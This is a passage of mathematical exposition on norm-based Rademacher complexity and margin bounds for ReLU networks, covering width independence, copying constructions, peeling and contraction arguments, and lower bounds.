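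Suppose the units of this layer have incoming weights w₁, …, w_H and take the outputs h(x) of the layer below as inputs. As before, let Sⱼ = Σᵢ εᵢσ(wⱼ·h(xᵢ)) measure how well unit j matches the random signs. By Hölder's inequality, a unit in the layer above whose weights have lp norm 1 can achieve a match of at most ‖(S₁, …, S_H)‖ₚ*, and the best weights reach this value. Because the ReLU is homogeneous, |Sⱼ| is at most aⱼS, where aⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ₚ and S is the best match that any unit of norm 1 achieves. The upper unit's match is therefore at most S·‖a‖ₚ*, whereas the group norm limits ‖a‖_q.

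The effect of width now depends on how large ‖a‖ₚ* can be when ‖a‖_q = 1. If q ≤ p*, the maximum is 1, reached by giving the whole norm to one unit, so additional units do not help. If q > p*, spreading the norm evenly across all H units gives the maximum. Each aⱼ is then H^(−1/q), and ‖a‖ₚ* equals H^(1/p* − 1/q), which grows with the width.

Width therefore drops out of the bound when q ≤ p*, or equivalently when

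1/p + 1/q ≥ 1.

| Bound | p | q | 1/p + 1/q | Width factor per hidden layer | Factor at H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-unit l1 | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-unit l2 | 2 | ∞ | 1/2 | √H | 10 |
| Overall l1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall l2 (weight decay) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall lp, p > 2 | p | p | 2/p | H^(1 − 2/p) | 10 for p = 4 |

The factors multiply across layers. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units pays a factor of 1,000 under a per-unit l2 bound.

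The mixed-norm class uses different exponents in different layers, so it is not a member of the family, but the derivation still covers it. The exponent p* came from the unit above, and q from the layer itself. In the mixed-norm class, every unit above the first layer has an l1 bound, so p* = ∞ and only the largest aⱼ matters. The norm inside each first-layer unit does not affect this comparison, so the first layer can use l2 without introducing a dependence on width.

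Neyshabur and colleagues show that the class of networks with k hidden layers and unlimited width is convex whenever 1/q ≤ (1/k)(1 − 1/p). The width condition requires 1/q ≥ 1 − 1/p. With one hidden layer, both conditions hold whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, which includes weight decay. With two or more hidden layers, both hold only if 1 − 1/p = 0, so that p = 1 and q = ∞. This is the per-unit l1 bound, the only member of the family for which these theorems guarantee both convexity and independence from width in deep networks. The convexity condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so other members might also have both properties.

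The theorem is less useful for comparing norms that satisfy the condition. It gives the same capacity bound for per-unit l1 and overall l1 constraints, although the overall constraint allows far fewer functions. Neyshabur and colleagues concede that the class with the overall constraint should have lower capacity than their bound suggests.

### Copying a unit defeats the per-unit l2 bound

The width factor is more than a weakness of the proof. Take a hidden unit with output h(x), put H identical copies in its place, and let a unit in the next layer average them. The result is h(x) again, and since h(x) is never negative, a ReLU passes it on unchanged. The averaging unit has H incoming weights of 1/H each. Their l1 norm is 1, but their l2 norm is

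√(H · 1/H²) = 1/√H,

or 0.1 for 100 copies. The copies have the same incoming weights as the original, so a per-unit bound charges nothing for them. Compared with a single unit whose output travels up through a weight of 1, the product of the per-unit l2 norms has fallen by a factor of √H, and the function is the same.

For general p and q, the copies multiply the norm of their layer by H^(1/q), and the averaging weights have lp norm H^(−1/p*). The product of norms therefore changes by a factor of H^(1/q − 1/p*), which is the inverse of the width factor when q > p*. Under weight decay (p = q = 2), the two effects cancel. Under an overall l1 bound (p = q = 1), copying multiplies the product of norms by H.

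Neyshabur and colleagues use copying to fit arbitrary labels with small norms. Their norms leave out the biases, but the following version includes them. The data are the 1,024 points whose ten coordinates are each 1 or −1. Each point has its own first-layer unit, with the point's coordinates as weights and a bias of −9. The unit's sum is 10 − 9 = 1 at its own point and at most 8 − 9 = −1 at every other, so it outputs 1 at its own point and 0 at the rest. Its weights and bias together have l2 norm √91 ≈ 9.5. For any labelling, a second-layer unit adds up the outputs of the units whose points are labelled plus. It outputs 1 on those points and 0 on the rest, and its weights have l2 norm at most √1,024 = 32.

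The product of the two norms is about 305. Copying the second-layer unit about 93,000 times and averaging the copies adds a third layer whose weights have l2 norm 1/305. The product for the three layers is then 1, and rescaling brings every unit's l2 norm to at most 1. Such networks can produce all 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings of these points, with a gap of 1 between the plus and minus values. More copies push the product towards zero, and higher input dimensions supply more points. With l1 norms, the same network has a product of up to 19 · 1,024 = 19,456, however many copies it contains.

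With three or more layers of weights, then, a per-unit l2 bound guarantees nothing about generalisation unless width is also limited. The same is true of every overall lp bound with p above 2. Weight normalisation, as used in practice, fixes the l2 norm of each unit's incoming weights, so it controls capacity only in combination with a limit on width. Xu and Wang report that it speeds up training, and it may be worth using for that reason.

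### Two layers escape only in a special form

Neyshabur and colleagues exempt two-layer networks from this conclusion, on the strength of a kernel that Cho and Saul introduced in 2009. The exemption depends on how the hidden layer is set up. In the kernel version, the hidden layer contains every possible unit of l2 norm 1, spread according to a fixed distribution, and training adjusts only the output weights u(w):

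f(x) = the average over w of u(w)σ(w·x), where the average of u(w)² is at most B².

This is a linear predictor on fixed features. If the inputs have l2 norm at most X, the features do too in the root-mean-square sense, so the linear bound BX/√n applies. Copying is impossible because the distribution fixes each unit's share.

A finite approximation with H units shows how the kernel class differs from an ordinary network. It computes (1/H)Σⱼuⱼσ(wⱼ·x), so its output weights are uⱼ/H. Their l2 norm is at most B/√H, which shrinks as the width H grows. Their l1 norm is at most B, because the average of |uⱼ| cannot exceed the root mean square of the uⱼ, which is at most B. The kernel class therefore satisfies the l1 condition on the output weights, although its definition doesn't state that condition.

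A constant l2 bound on the output weights of an ordinary two-layer network does not make width irrelevant. If we replace each hidden unit with c copies and its output weight v with c weights of v/√c, the l2 norm of the output weights stays the same, but the function becomes √c times as large. With unlimited width, the class therefore contains arbitrarily large multiples of each of its functions, so requiring a margin does not limit its capacity. The √H factor in the upper bound is thus unavoidable for one hidden layer too.

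### The price of width in online learning

In *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) quantify this drawback without assuming that the data come from a distribution. They study a learner that receives one input at a time, predicts a number, and then sees the correct value. An adversary chooses the inputs, but some fixed network in the class must fit all the correct values. They measure the learner's total squared loss over a sequence of any length.

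In the deep class, each hidden unit has incoming weights of l2 norm at most 1, each output weight lies between −1 and 1, and the output is clipped to the same range. For a fixed number k of hidden layers of width H, the best total loss is at most of order Hᵏ⁺¹, up to logarithmic factors. If the input dimension d is much larger than Hᵏ⁺¹, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to lose at least on the order of Hᵏ⁺¹·log(d/Hᵏ⁺¹). With a single ReLU and no output weight, a learner can achieve a constant total loss in every dimension.

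The exponent agrees with the group-norm theorem. Each hidden layer multiplies the complexity by √H. The output layer adds another factor of √H, because its H weights of size 1 have l2 norm √H. The loss grows with the square of the complexity, which gives Hᵏ⁺¹.

The adversary's networks are copying constructions. Half of the first-layer units compute σ(v·x) and the other half σ(−v·x), where v has length 1. Every weight in the later hidden layers is 1/√H and every output weight is 1. Before clipping, the network computes

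½ · H^((k+1)/2) · |v·x|.

With two hidden layers of only ten units, the multiplier is about 16, even though every hidden unit has an l2 norm of at most 1. For low-dimensional inputs, Doron-Arad and colleagues get a better guarantee by counting parameters. It is roughly Hd + kH², up to logarithms and a factor for depth, so it also depends on width.

### Weight decay and the origin of the mixed norm

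Weight decay lies on the boundary 1/p + 1/q = 1, and in a two-layer ReLU network, rescaling turns it into the mixed norm. For example, a hidden unit with one input, incoming weight 4 and output weight 1 computes 4σ(x) and adds 16 + 1 = 17 to the sum of squared weights. Rescaling both weights to 2 leaves the function unchanged and reduces the unit's contribution to 8, the smallest possible. If the incoming weight is instead rescaled to 1, the output weight becomes 4. The unit's minimum weight decay penalty is therefore twice the output weight it has when its incoming norm is fixed at 1.

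The proof extends this to whole networks. For a function f that some two-layer network computes, define two quantities:

- Q(f) is the smallest sum of squared weights among all two-layer ReLU networks that compute f;
- T(f) is the smallest l1 norm of the output weights among those networks whose first-layer units have l2 norm at most 1.

The claim is that Q(f) = 2T(f). Let aⱼ be the l2 norm of unit j's incoming weights, and let vⱼ be its output weight. Any unit with aⱼ = 0 or vⱼ = 0 contributes nothing, so it can be deleted.

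For one direction, take any network that computes f. By the earlier rescaling argument, its sum of squares is at least 2Σⱼaⱼ|vⱼ|. Since Σⱼaⱼ|vⱼ| is the l1 norm of the output weights after every first-layer unit is rescaled to norm 1, Q(f) ≥ 2T(f).

For the other direction, if a network has aⱼ ≤ 1 for every unit, rescaling can reduce its sum of squares to 2Σⱼaⱼ|vⱼ|, which is at most 2Σⱼ|vⱼ|. Hence Q(f) ≤ 2T(f), and combining this with the opposite inequality gives Q(f) = 2T(f).

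Minimising the training loss plus λ times the sum of squares therefore selects the same functions as minimising the loss plus 2λ times the l1 norm of the output weights, with the first-layer norms held to 1. Weight decay contains only squares, but it acts as an l1 penalty here because the function depends on products of two weights, and the sum of squares for a given product is smallest when the two factors are equal in size. Neyshabur and colleagues identify the resulting class with the "convex neural networks" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2005, which have an l1 penalty on the output layer and infinitely many hidden units available to it.

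Copying also leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged here. If we split the unit with weights 2 and 2 into four units with weights 1 and 1 each, the sum of squares is still 8.

With more hidden layers, one half of the argument survives. Rescale the units from the bottom up, so that each first-layer unit has l2 norm 1 and each later hidden unit has l1 norm 1, and pass the removed factors upwards. For two hidden layers, the output weights then have l1 norm

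Σⱼ|vⱼ| Σᵢ|(W₂)ⱼᵢ|aᵢ,

and applying Cauchy-Schwarz twice shows that this is at most ‖v‖₂ times the Frobenius norms of W₂ and W₁. The same steps work at any depth. Any ReLU network whose Frobenius norms multiply to G therefore computes a function in the mixed-norm class whose layer bounds multiply to G, so the mixed-norm class inherits every function that weight decay allows. The reverse step used the fact that each hidden unit has a single outgoing weight, which is true in a fully connected network with one output only when there is one hidden layer.

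### Why the spectral norm is not enough

The spectral norm is another natural candidate, because the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast a ReLU network's output can change with its input. It is at least as large as the largest l2 norm of any row and at most as large as the Frobenius norm, which can exceed it by a factor of √H. Copying a unit H times and averaging the copies does not reduce the product of spectral norms, because stacking H copies of a row produces a matrix with √H times the row's norm, which cancels the factor of 1/√H gained by averaging. Showing that the spectral norm fails to make width irrelevant therefore requires a layer of many different units.

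Golowich and colleagues use a diagonal matrix. Let the inputs have H coordinates, and let each of the n examples be X times one of the H coordinate directions, with n/H examples in each direction. A diagonal matrix has spectral norm 1 as long as no entry exceeds 1 in size, so all its entries can be chosen independently. The next step outputs the largest coordinate of the result, which for an example in direction j is X·max(0, wⱼ). Setting wⱼ to 1 where the random signs for direction j have a positive sum, and to −1 elsewhere, gains about √(n/H) per direction. Over H directions the complexity is of order

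X·H·√(n/H)/n = X√(H/n).

Under a Frobenius bound of 1, the H entries could each have size only 1/√H, and the factor √H would disappear. More generally, Golowich and colleagues consider Schatten norms. The Schatten p-norm of a matrix is the lp norm of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm is the case p = 2 and the spectral norm is the case p = ∞. For every p above 2, a factor of H^(1/2 − 1/p) remains.

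This lower bound has two limitations. For networks with more than one layer, it requires an activation that takes the maximum over a whole layer, so it does not apply to ReLUs acting on each unit separately. It also bounds the Rademacher complexity of the raw predictions, which can overstate the number of examples needed when the loss is bounded. For example, the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors in d dimensions grows in proportion to the norm bound, but their fat-shattering dimension never exceeds order d.

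In 2022, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, removed both limitations for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Let the output weights have l2 norm at most b, the hidden layer spectral norm at most B, and the inputs l2 norm at most X. For the ReLU, they prove that the fat-shattering dimension of the class at margin ε is at least of order

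(bBX)²·H/ε².

The number of examples needed for a distribution-free guarantee therefore grows in proportion to the width. Their theorem assumes that the activation has a kink at zero, as the ReLU and the leaky ReLU do. It also requires the input dimension to be at least some polynomial in the width, the norm bounds and 1/ε, and the expression above to exceed a constant multiple of 1 + B² + H.

The kink matters because applying a function to each entry of a matrix can greatly increase its spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) preserves the length of every vector, because its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Taking absolute values makes every entry ½, and the new matrix stretches ½(1, 1, 1, 1) from length 1 to length 2. Vardi and colleagues describe the same effect in random H×H matrices with entries ±1/√H.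 The spectral norm of such a matrix typically stays below a constant however large H is, but the matrix of absolute values has norm √H. Since the ReLU is half the sum of a number and its absolute value, applying it to each entry also makes the norm grow with H.

The Frobenius norm counts every entry of a matrix, so a weight matrix with H rows and spectral norm 1 can have a Frobenius norm as large as √H. For networks with one hidden layer, Vardi and colleagues prove that replacing the spectral bound with a Frobenius bound B removes the dependence on width for any L-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0. About (bBXL/ε)² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where b bounds the norm of the output weights, X bounds the norm of the inputs and ε is the allowed error. Earlier results using Frobenius bounds, including that of Golowich and colleagues, also covered deeper networks but required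 the activation to be positively homogeneous.

In networks with one hidden layer, a spectral bound is enough to make width irrelevant if the activation is sufficiently smooth. Vardi and colleagues prove this for polynomials, the error function (an S-shaped curve) and suitably smoothed versions of the ReLU, all of which have Taylor coefficients that shrink fast enough. Spreading a fixed spectral norm over many units makes each unit's input small, and a smooth activation is almost linear on small inputs, so the layer behaves much like a linear map. This argument fails for the ReLU, which has the same kink at every scale. Vardi and colleagues also find that a spectral bound is enough for certain convolutional networks, whose units share weights and so cannot vary independently like the rows of a general matrix.

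## From the class to a generalisation guarantee, step by step

Because of the l1 bounds above the first layer, adding units to a network in the mixed-norm class does not by itself raise the complexity of the class. We still have to determine how large that complexity is for given B, k and n. The proof uses peeling, which starts at the output and removes one layer at a time until only linear functions are left. Throughout, we assume that inputs have l2 norm at most 1 and that the activation σ is 1-Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0. Both conditions on σ hold for ReLU and tanh.

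### Peeling off one layer

Fix the sample and the random signs, and write S(f) = ε₁f(x₁) + … + εₙf(xₙ) for the match between f and the signs. The Rademacher complexity R(Fₖ) is 1/n times the average of the largest S(f) in the class. As the convex-hull description of the class showed, the output weights that match the signs best put everything on a single unit of the last hidden layer, so

sup over f in Fₖ of S(f) = B · sup over g in Fₖ₋₁ of |S(σ(g))|.

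The absolute value appears because that unit's output weight can be B or −B.

The next step removes σ. The contraction principle states that for any class of functions g,

E sup S(σ(g)) ≤ E sup S(g).

Its proof handles one example at a time. Fix every sign except ε₁, and let r(g) be the contribution of the other examples to the sum. Averaging over the two values of ε₁ gives

½ · sup over g and g′ of [σ(g(x₁)) − σ(g′(x₁)) + r(g) + r(g′)].

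Since σ is 1-Lipschitz, the difference of the first two terms is at most |g(x₁) − g′(x₁)|. Swapping g and g′ leaves r(g) + r(g′) unchanged, so the supremum is the same with or without the absolute value. This leaves the average over ε₁ of sup [ε₁g(x₁) + r(g)], in which σ no longer acts on the first example. Repeating the step for the other examples completes the proof, which Zhang and colleagues write out in their paper on random initialization.

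The principle compares suprema without absolute values, but the peeling step produced one. The class Fₖ₋₁ contains the zero function, and σ(0) = 0, so neither the supremum of S(σ(g)) nor that of −S(σ(g)) can be negative. The supremum of |S(σ(g))| is therefore at most their sum. Both have the same average, because flipping all the signs turns one into the other. Hence

E sup |S(σ(g))| ≤ 2 · E sup S(σ(g)) ≤ 2 · E sup S(g),

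and R(Fₖ) ≤ 2B · R(Fₖ₋₁). After k such steps only F₀ is left, the linear functions with l2 norm at most B, whose complexity is at most B/√n. The result is

R(Fₖ) ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁺¹/√n.

### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Golowich and colleagues point out that the factor of 2 in the absolute-value version of contraction is generally unavoidable. To see this with two examples, let the class contain a function g with the value 1 on both, and its negative. The larger |S| is 2 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ, so it averages 1. The contraction proof treats each example separately, so it also covers a different 1-Lipschitz function for each one. We can therefore leave the outputs on the first example unchanged and take absolute values on the second. The two functions become (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Whatever the signs are, one of the two has |S| = 2, so the average is 2. In a network, however,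 the same activation acts on every example, so this does not prove that the factor of 2 per layer is unavoidable there.

Odd activations, those with σ(−z) = −σ(z), avoid the factor 2ᵏ. If g belongs to Fₖ₋₁, so does −g, and S(σ(−g)) = −S(σ(g)), so the absolute value makes no difference and contraction applies directly. Neyshabur and colleagues use this argument for networks with l1 bounds in every layer. For the mixed-norm class it gives Bᵏ⁺¹/√n, with no separate factor for depth. In the paper on random initialization, Zhang and colleagues state a bound without 2ᵏ for every 1-Lipschitz activation with values between −1 and 1, but their proof drops the absolute value without comment, a step that relies on the activation being odd. The ReLU is not odd, so this argument does not remove the factor for ReLU networks.

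### Moving the factors inside a logarithm

Golowich and colleagues found a way to make the repeated doubling much cheaper. Let Z be the largest S(f) in Fₖ. By Jensen's inequality, every λ > 0 satisfies

E Z ≤ (1/λ) · ln E exp(λZ).

If removing a layer doubles the expectation on the right, the logarithm turns the doubling into an added term of (ln 2)/λ. Removing k layers then adds (k ln 2)/λ to the bound instead of multiplying it by 2ᵏ.

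This requires each step of the peeling to hold inside the exponential. The first step does because the exponential is increasing, so exp(λZ) equals the supremum of exp(λB|S(σ(g))|) over g in Fₖ₋₁. Removing the absolute value introduces a factor of 2, as before, because e^|z| ≤ eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ and the signs are symmetric.

Contraction needs a little more. Again fix every sign except ε₁. Let u and v be the suprema of r(g) + σ(g(x₁)) and r(g) − σ(g(x₁)), and let p and q be the same suprema without σ. The earlier proof showed that u + v ≤ p + q. Since σ(0) = 0 and σ is 1-Lipschitz, |σ(z)| ≤ |z|, and so neither u nor v can exceed the larger of p and q. For an increasing convex function such as the exponential, these two facts imply

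exp(λBu) + exp(λBv) ≤ exp(λBp) + exp(λBq).

Contraction therefore holds inside the exponential too, at no extra cost. (Golowich and colleagues cite Ledoux and Talagrand's textbook for the same statement with any convex increasing function.) One full peeling step now reads

E sup over Fₖ of exp(λS(f)) ≤ 2 · E sup over Fₖ₋₁ of exp(λB·S(g)).

After k steps, the remaining functions are linear, and the best of them has S equal to B times N = ‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖₂. This gives

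E Z ≤ (k ln 2)/λ + (1/λ) · ln E exp(λBᵏ⁺¹N).

The l2 argument for linear predictors shows that N is at most √n on average. Flipping one sign changes N by at most 2, so N rarely strays far from its average. The inequality behind McDiarmid's theorem makes this precise: ln E exp(μ(N − E N)) ≤ μ²n/2 for every μ. Setting μ = λBᵏ⁺¹ gives

E Z ≤ (k ln 2)/λ + Bᵏ⁺¹√n + λB²ᵏ⁺²n/2.

A large λ makes the first term small and the last one large. The best choice, λ = √(2k ln 2)/(Bᵏ⁺¹√n), makes them equal. Dividing by n gives the bound for the mixed-norm class:

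R(Fₖ) ≤ Bᵏ⁺¹(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n.

For k = 3, B = 2 and n = 60,000, the linear part Bᵏ⁺¹√n is about 3,920. Simple peeling doubles it three times, to about 31,400. The new bound instead adds about 1,330 to the linear part for each of the three activations and another 4,000 for the last term, for a total of about 11,900.

| Hidden layers k | Depth factor from simple peeling, 2ᵏ | Depth factor from the exponential argument |
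|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.7 |

With one hidden layer, simple peeling is slightly better. With two or more, the exponential argument is better, and its advantage grows with depth. A function that grows faster than the exponential would reduce the effect of the doublings further, because its inverse grows more slowly. But the last step requires controlling the expectation of that function of N, which Golowich and colleagues note is hard when the function grows faster than the exponential. Removing the remaining √k requires other methods. The review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, still bases its norm-based statistical bounds on this contraction-and-peeling argument.

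### The neighbouring theorems

The bound above combines Lemma 2 of Golowich and colleagues, which peels layers with l1 row bounds, with the l2 calculation that ends their proof for Frobenius norms. They do not state a theorem for the mixed-norm class, and their two theorems each use the same norm in every layer.

In the all-l1 theorem, the first layer also has an l1 bound and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The factor √(2k ln 2) + 1 becomes 2√(k + 2 + ln d). Counting only the k activations, and keeping a factor of ½ that the proof drops, improves this to √(2(k + 1 + ln d)), which is the form Maiale and colleagues quote. The logarithm of d enters at the last step, where the maximum over d coordinates replaces N. It is added to the depth under the square root, so with 784 inputs and three hidden layers the improved factor is only about 4.6. The mixed-norm factor is 3.0, but for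 inputs of l2 norm at most 1. If the images keep pixel values between 0 and 1, their l2 norm can reach 28, and the mixed-norm factor rises to 85. As with linear predictors, though, the two values of B measure different things.

The Frobenius theorem replaces Bᵏ⁺¹ with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Its depth factor is √(2(k+1) ln 2) + 1, because the proof counts one doubling per weight matrix when one per activation is enough. The theorem also requires a positively homogeneous activation. A Frobenius bound limits a layer's norm as a whole, so the norm can be distributed among units in different ways. To show that the maximum is reached when one unit has all of it, the proof has to factor each unit's norm out of σ. Per-unit l1 bounds limit each unit separately, so Lemma 2 doesn't need this step and also holds for tanh.

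For ReLU networks with a single output, the Frobenius class lies inside the mixed-norm class with the same product of norms G. The mixed-norm bound therefore applies to the Frobenius class too, so the complexity of that class is at most G(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n.

### What the numbers say about the product of norms

For three hidden layers and 60,000 examples, the two bounds on Rademacher complexity are:

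| B | Product of norms, B⁴ | Simple peeling | Exponential argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 81 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 327 | 124 |

The standard theorem bounds the generalisation gap by twice the complexity plus a small confidence term. For a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, the gap is at most about 0.40 plus the confidence term when B = 2. When B = 3 the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, so it is vacuous. When B = 10 it is more than 200.

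Depth affects the complexity bound almost entirely through the product of the layers' norm bounds. If B = 1, a network with 100 hidden layers has a complexity of at most 0.05. If B = 2, ten hidden layers are enough to make the product 2,048 and the complexity bound about 39. If each layer has its own norm bound, the product of those bounds replaces Bᵏ⁺¹ in every formula.

With three hidden layers, reducing the complexity to 0.1 by adding data takes about 240,000 examples for B = 2, 6 million for B = 3 and 92 billion for B = 10. Each doubling of B multiplies the number of examples by 256.

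The product is not an artefact of the proof. Maiale and colleagues show for the all-l1 ReLU class that the complexity must grow in proportion to it, because the class contains linear functions of that size. The same construction works here. Two first-layer units compute σ(w·x) and σ(−w·x), the layers above pass both values up with weights of B, and the output unit takes their difference with weights B/2 and −B/2. The result is a linear function whose weight vector can have any l2 norm up to Bᵏ⁺¹/2. If all inputs have length 1, the lower bound for linear predictors then gives

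R(Fₖ) ≥ Bᵏ⁺¹/(2√2·√n).

With B = 10 and k = 3 the lower bound is about 14, so no proof could give a smaller upper bound on the complexity of the raw outputs. The upper bound is about 8.6 times the lower one at this depth. That gap leaves the case B = 3 undecided, because its complexity could be anywhere between 0.12 and 1.0.

The choice of loss contributes a constant factor to the bound. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) follows the standard route for squared error, with predictions and labels between −1 and 1. The loss is then at most 4 and 4-Lipschitz in the prediction, so the bound multiplies the complexity by 8. In the mixed-norm class with B = 2, outputs can reach 16, so they need to be clipped to this range first. Clipping does not raise the complexity because it is 1-Lipschitz. The resulting bound on the gap is about 1.6, compared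 with a maximum loss of 4.

### A margin bound on misclassification

Let the labels be y = ±1, so that f classifies an example correctly when its margin yf(x) is positive. We replace the discontinuous 0–1 loss with the ramp loss, which the standard theorem covers. The ramp loss equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least γ, and falls linearly in between. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and its slope is at most 1/γ in absolute value.

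A mistake always costs 1 under the ramp loss, so the misclassification rate is at most the expected ramp loss. On the training set, only examples with a margin below γ cost anything, and none costs more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the mixed-norm class therefore satisfies

misclassification rate ≤ (fraction of training examples with yf(x) < γ) + (2Bᵏ⁺¹/γ)(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

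Zhang and colleagues use a hinge loss for the same purpose. Their network separates the whole training set with a fixed margin, so the first term is zero. The hinge loss keeps rising as misclassification gets worse, and capping it at 1 gives the ramp loss, which stays within the range that the standard theorem requires. Golowich and colleagues note that the argument also applies to networks with several outputs, as used for problems with more than two classes, if the proof first removes the loss.

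The norms and the margin affect the guarantee only through the ratio Bᵏ⁺¹/γ. Doubling the output weights doubles both every margin and the product of norms, so the ratio stays the same. Since no output exceeds Bᵏ⁺¹ in size, the ratio cannot usefully fall below 1. With k = 3, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the best possible guarantee is an error of at most about 0.03, for a network that classifies every training example correctly with the largest margin its norms allow.

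Suppose a network with B = 2 has a margin of at least 1 on 99% of the training examples and at least 4 on 95% of them. With γ = 1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.006, or about 0.42. With γ = 4, it is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.006, or about 0.16. The larger γ gives a smaller bound here, even though more examples fall below that margin. But the theorem holds for a γ chosen in advance, and the best value can't be known before training.

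### Norms measured after training

The value of B raises the same difficulty as that of γ. The theorem applies to every function in a class fixed in advance, but ordinary training does not confine the weights to any class. Golowich and colleagues point to a standard remedy, which Koltchinskii and Panchenko had used for margins. The remedy is to prove the bound for a grid of values at once, then use the grid value just above the measured one.

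For ReLU networks, a single grid is enough. Let M be the product of the layer norms of the trained network f, where the norm is the largest l2 row norm for the first layer and the largest l1 row norm for each later layer. Dividing the output weights by M gives the function f/M, which is in the class whose layer bounds multiply to 1. A margin of γ for f is a margin of γ/M for f/M, so the class can stay fixed and only the ratio a = M/γ varies.

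Apply the margin bound to this class with the ratios 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and allow the bound for ratio 2ʲ to fail with probability δ/((j+1)(j+2)). These probabilities add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds then hold together. For a measured ratio a ≥ 1, take the smallest j with 2ʲ ≥ a. Rounding the ratio up to 2ʲ lowers the margin threshold from γ to M/2ʲ, which cannot increase the fraction of low-margin examples, and 2ʲ is less than 2a. Every ReLU network with k hidden layers, of any width and with any weights, therefore satisfies for every γ up to M

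misclassification rate ≤ (fraction of training examples with yf(x) < γ) + (4M/γ)(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n + √(ln((j+1)(j+2)/δ)/(2n)).

If γ exceeds M, every example has a margin below γ, and the bound is trivially true.

Using the doubling grid can double the middle term and makes the last one slightly larger. For k = 3, n = 60,000, δ = 0.01, M = 17 and γ = 1, the last two terms would add up to about 0.43 if M and γ were fixed in advance. The doubling grid rounds 17 up to 32 and gives 0.80. A finer grid, in which each value is 1.1 times the one before, rounds 17 up to 17.4 and gives 0.44. The finer grid has many more values to cover, but they affect the last term only through a logarithm, so it rises from 0.006 with M and γ fixed to 0.010.

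The guarantee covers all sets of weights, so anyone who applies it can first rescale the hidden units to make M as small as possible. In the three-unit example network with rows of norm 1, 1 and 2, this lowers M from 4 to 2.5 without changing the function the network computes.

With activations such as tanh, we cannot move norms between layers, so each layer needs its own grid. Rounding every norm up by a factor of up to 2 could then multiply their product by 2ᵏ⁺¹. Spacing the grid points by a ratio of 1 + 1/(k+1) keeps the total increase below a factor of e ≈ 2.7. The logarithms from the k+1 grids add up under the square root, so the last term grows roughly as √(k+1). In a related bound from *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), measuring the norms afterwards likewise introduces logarithmic factors of the norms and a factor of √L, where L is the number of layers.

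### The assumptions

The guarantee rests on the following conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and new examples come from the same distribution. Rotated or shifted copies of an image do not count as further independent examples.
- Every input has l2 norm at most 1. If the limit is X instead, the complexity grows by a factor of X.
- The activation acts on each unit separately, is 1-Lipschitz and is zero at zero. A Lipschitz constant of L in place of 1 multiplies the complexity by Lᵏ. If σ(0) is not zero, its contribution counts as a bias.
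- The weights satisfy the norm bounds of the mixed-norm class, with those that supply biases included. The measured version replaces this with the norms of the trained network.
- The loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the prediction. The ramp loss meets this condition automatically.
- The choice of depth, activation and input scaling does not depend on the training sample.

The width, the training algorithm and the relation between inputs and labels are all free.

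The norm condition fails most easily. A hidden unit with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.03 has an l2 norm of 0.95 but an l1 norm of 30. If the first layer has norm 1 and each of the three layers above it contains such a unit, the product of the norms is 27,000, and the complexity bound with 60,000 examples is about 335. Nothing in ordinary training prevents this, because weight decay and similar penalties do not single out l1 row norms in the upper layers. The measured version still holds for such a network, but most training examples would need margins in the hundreds to bring the middle term of the margin bound below 1. Measurements would be needed to tell whether trained networks have norms this large relative to their margins.

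## How much the guarantee must depend on depth

The bound for the mixed-norm class, Bᵏ⁺¹(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n, depends on the depth k through both the product of the layer norms, Bᵏ⁺¹, and the explicit factor √(2k ln 2) + 1. No proof can remove the product. The explicit factor can be removed under some conditions, though usually with a drawback.

### The product of norms

The linear functions in the class give a lower bound of Bᵏ⁺¹/(2√2·√n) for inputs of length 1. Maiale and colleagues prove an all-l1 version, in which the largest root-mean-square value of any input coordinate replaces the length. If that value is as large as the limit on the inputs allows, their upper bound is 4√(k + 1 + ln d) times the lower bound, or about 13 times with three hidden layers and 784 inputs.

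A less favourable sample narrows the gap for the mixed-norm class. By Khintchine's inequality, which Maiale and colleagues also use, |Σεᵢaᵢ| is on average at least √(Σaᵢ²/2). A class that contains both f and −f therefore has a complexity of at least the root-mean-square output of f divided by √(2n). A single chain of ReLUs with weights of norm B computes Bᵏ⁺¹σ(u·x), where u has length 1. If every input equals u, every output is Bᵏ⁺¹, so the complexity on this sample is at least Bᵏ⁺¹/√(2n).

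| Hidden layers k | Lower bound, times √n/Bᵏ⁺¹ | Upper bound, times √n/Bᵏ⁺¹ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 12.8 | 18 |

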